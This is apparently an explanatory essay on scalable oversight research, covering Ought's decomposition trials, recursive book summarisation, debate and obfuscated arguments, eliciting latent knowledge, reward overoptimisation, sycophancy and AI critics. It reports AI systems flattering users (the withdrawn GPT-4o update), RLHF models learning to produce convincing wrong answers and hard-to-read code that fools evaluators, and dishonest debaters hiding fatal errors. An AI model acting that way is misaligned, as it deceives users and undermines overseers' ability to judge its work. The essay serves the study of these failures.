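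In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it proposed different answers. One expert was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, the experts gave competing answers, and a new judge with the same limits decided between them, asking further questions if necessary.

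By that autumn, more than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many participants found strategies that suited the rules of the game or album reviews and probably wouldn't work elsewhere. One tree grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months.

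Ought's last experiment of this kind was simpler. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw a single step, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely the step was to be valid. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

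| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The numbers make the method look better than it is, because Ought (2020) chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. With two other pass marks, accuracy for the full arguments was 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

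The comparison between the last two rows matters most for amplification, because it shows what an extra layer of decomposition adds. The difference is one or two claims, and Ought said its results didn't show whether it was significant. Judges of the full arguments could also read slightly more text. The experiment therefore suggests, unsurprisingly, that quotes help people judge a review they haven't read, but it provides no good evidence that splitting the argument further helps.

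One of the errors involved a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was scattered across it, and a rebuttal could include only 200 characters of quotes. Ought thought it would help to let the second expert make arguments as well as pick quotes, but it hadn't tested this.

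### Why Ought stopped

Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* presents Elicit as part of the same mission to automate open-ended reasoning and mentions the end of the experiments only in passing.

Ought's earlier reports suggest this was likely because trees of people were slow and expensive, and language models weren't ready to replace them. Ought had trained GPT-2 to break up questions such as how many cells there are in a species of tiny frog. The model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. A system that used GPT-2 to break up trivia questions and Google to look up the parts got about 30% of them right.

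Ought kept working on decomposition. It later chained calls to language models to assess the strength of evidence from randomised trials, as its co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller mentions in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*.

Still, many people took the experiments as a bad sign for amplification. The forum post *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* describes this pessimism but questions whether it is justified. Ought was trying to split problems into pieces a person could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require. In Christiano's example of a team writing a textbook on relativity, each member has a whole day.

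Ought's trees also lacked distillation, so participants had to work through every branch, although the lab sometimes had a fully informed person fill in the less interesting ones. The unfinished two-month tree is therefore weak evidence against amplification, which uses distillation to avoid this problem. It is more worrying that a second layer showed no clear benefit, but the experiment could easily have missed a benefit because it had only 49 arguments and noisy judges.

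### Summarising whole books

OpenAI ran the first large test with language models. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. Christiano and Leike managed the team.

Summaries of novels are hard to supervise mainly because novels are long. Most people can judge a summary of a novel they have just read, but labellers took more than 12 hours to read a novel. The project therefore tested scalable oversight in the narrower 2016 sense, not oversight of tasks that people can't evaluate at all.

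The model summarised a book like this:

1. A program cuts the text into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can. An average book gives about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries together, and the model summarises the result. This leaves about 20 summaries.
4. The program and the model repeat this until one summary is left, usually after two more levels.

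At each step, the model's input also included as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide the story so far.

Wu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate summaries written by labellers, then trained it on individual steps with ordinary RLHF. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model was summarising. At the top of the tree, that text was a few shorter summaries, perhaps a page or two in total, so a labeller could choose the better summary of a novel without reading any of it.

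This saved a lot of time, because reading a whole book and writing a summary took more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. The project collected about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons. In the same hours, contractors could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. The gap would be smaller if each reader wrote several summaries of the same book, but Wu and colleagues had difficulty getting contractors to write several distinct ones.

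For the final test, the labellers did read the books. Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books, though on average its summaries were significantly worse than human ones.

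### What the summaries missed

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. They often left out important details or misunderstood the context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

The training method had no good way to catch such a mistake at higher levels. A labeller at the next level would see a marriage proposal in the input and reasonably prefer a summary that mentioned it. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original text, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. This would have been closer to amplification, where the helpers' answers inform the person's judgment but the person can ask more questions. They chose the simpler version because GPT-3 could process only 2,048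 tokens at a time and because checking the book would have made the labellers' job harder.

Information can disappear even if every summary is accurate. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details across a book. Each detail is too minor to include in a summary of its chapter, so the theme never reaches the final summary. In a mystery, the importance of an early detail may not be clear until hundreds of pages later. Ought's judges had faced a similar problem with the supposed high-school activists.

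A different decomposition might recover the missing themes, but better labellers wouldn't, and neither would a larger model that still had to summarise each passage separately. A person who suspected a love story could ask what each chapter reveals about two characters' feelings for each other, then ask more about the chapters where something changed. The original form of amplification allows this, whereas OpenAI's program always asked for a summary. The missing themes are therefore evidence against this decomposition, but only weak evidence that no decomposition would work. Wu and colleagues expected that learning how to split up the task would help with some of these problems, but perhaps not all.

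### How close this was to amplification

Wu and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, because models trained on small tasks help people supervise larger ones. They also see it as a form of recursive reward modelling. But it differs from the 2018 algorithm in several ways.

A program split each book by a fixed rule, so neither a person nor a model had to work out what the subtasks should be. This is possible because a long text is easy to divide and every part needs the same kind of work. There is no such rule for dividing up the work of writing a research report on climate policy, another example in the paper.

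Training also began with passages from the opening of each book and moved up the tree once those summaries looked good enough, whereas the 2018 algorithm sampled questions of all sizes from the start. Wu and colleagues never trained a model to summarise a whole book directly. GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book, and they didn't expect distillation to save much computing, because most of it went into summarising the individual passages. An average book took more than 200 calls to the model. The project therefore tested a form of amplification without this kind of distillation.

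Training on the higher levels of the tree gave disappointing results. A model trained only on the first section of each book (10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them) summarised whole books about as well as models trained on every level. More training on the full tree made the largest model worse. The team never found out why and couldn't rule out a bug.

The human feedback also got worse at higher levels. Labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, and coherence fell at each level. Here the helpers' mistakes made the overseer's judgment less reliable as tasks got larger, whereas amplification is supposed to improve it.

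The project showed that people who hadn't read a book could help train a model to summarise it. This was a success for decomposition, and it relied on the model generalising from short passages to long books. But the decomposition assumption requires helpers to keep improving the result round after round, and training on the higher levels produced no measurable gain.

RLHF did well again. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written examples and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written examples, and comparisons took about a third as long to collect as written examples. Within a few years, language models could read a whole novel at once, so they no longer needed a tree to summarize it. But a person checking the summary would still have to spend 12 hours reading the book.

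### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano tested debate at OpenAI with human debaters and judges, and reported the results in *Debate update* in December 2020.

The team found and fixed several problems with the original rules, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. According to the summary in *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, the team had no fix for this and thought it might be an important limitation.

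For example, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, some number from 2 to 89 would divide it exactly, and she says none does. Bob knows she is wrong, because if 8,051 were prime, dividing $2^{8050}$ by it would leave a remainder of 1, and a quick calculation shows that it doesn't. But he can't tell from this calculation which number divides 8,051.

Alice splits her claim into two parts, that no number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051 and that no number from 46 to 89 does. In the earlier debate about how many primes there are below one million, Bob knew the true count for each half, so he could always challenge a false one. Here he has to guess which half to challenge. If he picks the first, everything Alice says from then on will be true, and he will lose. The only number in the range that divides 8,051 is 83, so if he guesses at every split, his chance of reaching it is about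 1 in 88.

Bob could try all 88 divisions. That would be hopeless for a number with several hundred digits, though his quick calculation would still work. He could also win this debate by explaining that calculation to the judge. The problem is worse when an expert is sure that a conclusion is wrong but can't break the reasons into steps a judge can follow.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists there is an error somewhere. The number 8,053 is prime, and an honest Alice would defend that claim with the same argument. If a vague objection were enough to win, a dishonest Bob could defeat her too.

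*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is hard to avoid. An AI may reach its answer by a fairly short calculation, but a version in which a person can judge every step may be much longer. If the AI took a million steps and the longer version took the square of that number, it would have a trillion steps, far too many to write out. Debate avoids writing them all out by following only one path through the steps, but someone must know which path leads to the error.

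Amplification has the same weakness. The person in the tree might ask a copy of the model whether any number from 46 to 89 divides 8,051. The copy can answer only if it can do the search itself or has learned a shortcut. If the number is too large for either, neither the person nor the copies will find the error.

This is a stronger objection to the theory than Ought's results or the book experiment. Better instructions or a better app wouldn't solve it. A larger model could find errors that can't currently be found, but a dishonest debater using the same model could build longer arguments. But Barnes and Christiano did not show that most important questions allow such arguments.

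### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial answer, called prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one the judge can check.

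Bob no longer has to find the error. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and one of them is false. Bob can't tell which, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. If he treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

He can therefore doubt her conclusion without rejecting any particular step. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong by a meaningful amount, which is hard if she doesn't know where the error is either. If she can find it, an estimator with similar computing power should be able to learn to find it too.

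Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules using about as much computation as the opponent. The proof assumes that the honest debater has a "stable" argument, meaning its conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the estimates. Alice's 100-step argument isn't stable, because if Bob raised each estimate from 99% to 99.9%, the chance that every step is true would rise from 37% to 90%.

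So an honest Alice could lose with a long chain of reasoning even if every step were true. Bob would give each step a 99% probability, and she could show only that he was off by one percentage point. She would do better with several independent lines of evidence, so that the conclusion holds even if each is somewhat doubtful. When no stable argument exists, the rules still discourage dishonesty, but they may not let the honest debater win. The system would then be less useful, but not necessarily less safe.

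The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training would produce one. Nor does it establish that true answers to important questions usually have stable arguments, or that a model could find them. The judge also has to be right about the small claims at the end, so a systematic human error there could still decide the debate. The obfuscated-arguments problem is less serious for the theory than it seemed in 2020, but nobody has solved it in general.

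### Christiano changes direction

Christiano still thought amplification might be useful when he returned to theoretical work in early 2021. In a comment apparently written by him under *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, he calls it a plausible way to train superhuman systems but says every version so far is unsatisfactory in some way.

He gives two reasons for moving on. The first is that obfuscated arguments limit the useful size of a tree. A tree can still be far larger than anything the overseer could examine, but the limit now seemed to depend on how capable the models are.

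The second is what he called "inaccessible information", which a model has learned but its overseer cannot extract or check. A model trained on millions of train journeys might accurately predict how many people will use a new line, without any reasoning that a person could divide into subquestions. A tree of people working from general knowledge might never match it. Amplification would then produce a less capable system than ordinary training, and the competitiveness assumption would fail. Christiano had discussed some of these limits before 2018, but at the time he didn't know whether they would require a new algorithm or only adjustments.

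His next proposal was imitative generalisation. It searches for a set of written notes, $z$, that people can use to make good predictions:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

$P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the notes in themselves. $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that people who have the notes would assign to $y_i$, the known answer for the example $x_i$. The best notes, $z^*$, are both plausible and useful for predicting the known answers.

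For the transit plan, $z$ could be a handbook on how passengers choose their routes. A good handbook would let people predict how busy existing lines are. They would then use it to judge the proposed line, and a model would learn to imitate their judgments. This gives the overseer knowledge from data, which splitting up a question can't provide. If the handbook is too long for one person to read, amplification could help people use it.

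Christiano saw this as closely related to amplification. In the comment, he said it relies on very similar assumptions and that the limits of HCH apply to it in basically the same way. He also acknowledged that it doesn't handle every case, and said he and his colleagues were concentrating on the hardest ones.

That work led to a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published in December 2021. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The people would still see a diamond, but the AI might know what had happened. The problem is how to train the AI to report what it knows.

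If people reward answers that look correct to them, the AI could learn to be honest, or it could learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. Both behaviors produce the same answers in every case that people can check, so the training data fits both equally well. This is a more serious version of the robot hand problem from 2017, when the researchers could see what had gone wrong. Amplification would help if enough subquestions could reveal the theft, but the report's goal is a method that works even when they can't.

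Christiano changed direction partly because he was looking for methods with no identifiable case in which they would go badly wrong. In the same comment, he writes that recursive reward modelling clearly fails in some possible situations, but that these may arise only long after AI has changed the world. He wasn't comfortable relying on that in his own research, but he called this "just a methodological choice" and said most people care more about whether a method works in practice. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he still considered debate and recursive reward modelling plausible ways to align mildly superhuman systems. His move to theory is therefore good evidence that amplification doesn't solve every case, but not evidence that it would fail on the systems companies are likely to build first.

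### Were the models too small?

According to the comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, also apparently Christiano's, decomposition needed models about two orders of magnitude larger than Curie. That would be a simpler explanation for the slow progress.

OpenAI never published Curie's size, but outside estimates put it at about 7 billion parameters. If he meant parameters, the method would need a model with about 700 billion, four times as many as the largest model in the book experiment. That experiment gives his explanation some support, because RLHF improved on imitation much more in the 175-billion-parameter model than in the 6-billion one. GPT-2, which Ought used for its attempts at automatic decomposition, was smaller still.

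However, model size can't explain the difficulties Ought had with human participants, who understood English far better than any language model of the time. They lacked time, practice and a way to reuse finished work, all of which larger models could eventually supply. But if more capable helpers still can't convey evidence that is spread thinly across a text, the problem is the decomposition itself.

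Christiano's estimate is an explanation after the fact, and on its own it could excuse almost any failure. But it also implies that decomposition should start to work on models about a hundred times larger than Curie. Developers have since trained models well beyond that scale, so the same explanation would not cover an experiment that fails today.

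## Evidence that human evaluators can be misled, 2022 to 2026

Amplification is worth the trouble only if people lose the ability to judge what models produce. In 2018, the evidence that they would was mostly thought experiments. Once RLHF systems were widely used, researchers could study those systems' errors and investigate whether raters had caused them.

The failures alone don't settle this, because several different faults can lead RLHF to reward a bad response. For an AI that designs transit systems, they might look like this:

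| Fault | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model mispredicts its raters | It gives high scores to enormously long plans that raters would reject | More comparisons, a larger reward model or less optimisation |
| Raters prefer agreeable answers | They favour a plan that praises their idea for a station, though they could see that the site is bad | Different raters, questions or instructions |
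| Raters can't tell whether an answer is correct | They don't notice that the passenger forecast is wrong | More time, expertise or help |

Amplification was mainly meant to help raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct, by giving them better information. A reward model can still mispredict a well-informed rater, and a well-informed rater can still enjoy flattery. These faults also overlap in practice. For example, someone who can't check a forecast may judge it by whether it matches what they already thought.

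### When the reward model is wrong

By 2020, OpenAI's summarisation team had seen summaries get worse while predicted reward kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quantified this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Doing this with people would have taken a huge number of comparisons, so they put a model in the raters' place. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward, and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked what happened to the true reward. It followed this curve:

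$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the true reward changes like this:

| Distance $d$ | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 |

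The predicted reward rises throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watched only that number would see no sign of a problem.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes, the first of which is noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random error of the same size, a response that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average. Noise of this kind makes the true reward rise more slowly than the predicted one, but it can't make the true reward fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may still give longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

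Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimisation, as were those trained on more comparisons, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more than smaller ones. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons could help much more. Suppose a developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the true reward becomes

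$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the example above, going straight to a distance of 8 gives a true reward of 1.3, while four rounds of 2 each give 5.8. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve and left testing it to later work.

The curve seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods like DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the theory. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

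These experiments don't test whether people can judge hard tasks, because a model takes the raters' place and its judgements count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the gap between what raters choose and what they want as a separate source of overoptimisation, citing the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. They add that recursive reward modelling is an approach to that problem.

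### Agreeing with the user

Sycophantic models tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the researchers asked a question, then replied to the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the assistants often accepted the error even though they could name the right poet when asked.

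To see whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset and had GPT-4 compare them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people had chosen. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

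Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with the user is often the right thing to do. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the responses were in three sets of human comparisons. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The remaining pairs were ties. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

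Groups of raters differ in whether they prefer the more agreeable response when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about moral and personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Even a slight preference can matter, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the effect. If the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$, the best policy under the reward and KL penalty changes that probability by

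$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

$m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, $m_0$ is the average over its other responses, and $Z$ is the average over all its responses. As before, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose raters who see a false belief choose the agreeing response 52.5% of the time, about the overall lean in Community Alignment with ties excluded. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.1 higher. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the responses don't otherwise differ, $m_1$ is 2.7 times $m_0$. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time will now do so 40% of the time, but a model that already corrected its users reliably, agreeing only 1% of the time, will still agree less than 3% of the time.

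That is what an ideal optimiser would do with a biased reward. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three real models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After instruction tuning, which is imitation, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one of the others, the rate at which SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers under pressure fell from 53.4% to 48.0%.

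These models had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained with DPO or a similar method, so commercial RLHF may have different effects. Some of the examples they imitated may also have come from models that had already learned to please raters. Still, the result suggests that not every sycophantic answer is a product of human feedback.

Raters' preference for agreement does not show that they have reached the limit of their judgement, because a rater may know that a claim is false and still like a response that agrees with it. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Some of those people may have been fooled, but others may just have preferred the friendlier answer.

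### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday, it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong, and the company began restoring the old version on Monday.

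OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account estimates how much each change contributed.

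The update's results on the standard tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response.

This was a failure of human feedback in a product with 500 million weekly users, but it is weak evidence that people couldn't judge the model. Some experts had doubts before the release, and the problem was plain within days. A thumbs-up records only whether one reply pleased one person. Someone could like fifty flattering replies in a row and still see later that the flattery was bad for them. OpenAI had people who could recognise the problem, but it gave more weight to a measure that didn't capture it.

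### More convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, which is the fault that amplification was designed to fix.

The experiment had two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a story or article of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the full text and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge the program, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

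The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Their evaluators tended to write only two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

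| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF made the models' answers hardly any more correct, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

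On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on the earlier model's and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy. But the RLHF model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. On the reading task, the RLHF model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

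When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the harm.

The evaluators had three minutes for a text that takes about 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, they were wrong about 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The benchmark's correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so people can do this task if they are paid for enough time. The study therefore tests scalable oversight in the narrower 2016 sense, where good judgement exists but is expensive. It doesn't show what happens when nobody can judge the answer, however much is spent.

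### What the models couldn't see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had hoped to build on the result, raised a more damaging objection. For their 2026 ICLR paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and reran part of the reading experiment.

Chandna and colleagues found that the original code cut off each text after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text. In most cases, then, the policy couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing. When the researchers reran the code, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

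They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the policy reason before it answered. With the general reward model, RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

Because the researchers made several changes at once, they also tested the new model and prompts without access to the text. The policy did little better than guessing, so access to the text explains most of the gain in accuracy. But its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original decline may have had more to do with the particular model or prompts than with the missing text.

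The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to simulate flawed supervision. They had never rewarded deception or trained the models on examples of it. They said that shortening inputs is common in RL software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long document.

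This defends a narrower claim than the paper made. Wen and colleagues presented their results as the product of "standard, innocuous practices". An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the text, but they never discuss what this means for the result or mention that the policy's texts were cut short. A person in a hurry can at least skim a document or look up a quotation. A developer who found that a reward model had no access to the document would normally fix it.

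So the reading experiment is poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The policy was trained against a reward model that didn't have the whole text and couldn't check the policy's claims, yet it also became better at misleading people. The original evaluators had the whole text but not enough time to check the claims, and they approved many more wrong answers after training.

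The programming result has held up somewhat better. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun it, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The result is also limited as evidence about RLHF because the reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human judgments.

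### From a diagnosis to a remedy

There is strong evidence that reward models make errors and that some raters favour agreement, though it is less clear how much of models' sycophancy comes from raters. The evidence that raters can't tell whether an answer is correct is weaker. People in a hurry miss errors, and training can make the errors harder to find. The copying summariser of 2019 was already evidence that hurried raters take shortcuts. But the evaluation-limit claim is about tasks that even careful people can't evaluate. Testing it would require capable experts with plenty of time, and questions whose answers the researchers know independently.

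Even if those experts failed, it wouldn't follow that amplification would succeed. Most of the failures above have simpler fixes that don't need a tree of assistants. Readers could have 15 minutes instead of three, programmers could run the benchmark's full set of tests, and OpenAI could give its expert testers more say.

When easy fixes aren't enough, the assistants have to catch the mistakes the person misses, but they are copies of the model that made those mistakes. Suppose the model supports a wrong answer with an invented statistic. If a copy searches the text for the statistic, it will find that it isn't there, and the person can reject the answer. But if the copy rates the figure as plausible, as the original model did, it may confirm it and leave the person more confident in the wrong answer.

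## Using AI to help human evaluators, 2022 to 2026

In amplification, a person directs a team of copies of an AI model over repeated rounds. Most experiments after the book-summarising project only gave the person one AI helper, or two that argued with each other, and measured whether the person's judgement improved. Few then trained a model on the improved judgements.

### Critiques of summaries

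Leike's team at OpenAI started by training language models to point out flaws in summaries that answered a question about a text (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting is a video game. The same model was trained to write summaries and to criticise them, so any information it could use to write a summary should also have been available when it criticised one.

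Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts. Those who could see eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. To check that the labellers weren't just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms weren't mostly invalid.

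Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster. Amplification needs a similar pattern, because the AI helpers have to keep up with the model they help to judge.

The researchers also got a less encouraging result when they compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary and a person judged how serious the criticisms were. The first way worked better, and larger models didn't narrow the gap. The models may therefore detect flaws that they don't put into words, which would be a small version of Christiano's inaccessible information. But a model might instead recognise a careless labeller's writing style and mark the summary down without noticing any particular mistake. On addition problems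 and reading-comprehension questions, the method using critiques worked better.

People needed at most about ten minutes to judge one of these summaries, so the task wasn't too hard for them. Saunders and colleagues left training a model on the assisted judgements for future work.

### CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI tried the idea on computer code, using RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. To produce a critique, a search procedure generated several candidates with CriticGPT and chose one by weighing predicted rating against the number of problems raised.

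Inserting the bugs let contractors tell whether a critique had missed one, which is hard to do when they haven't found the bug themselves.

The contractors reviewing code had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, but CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

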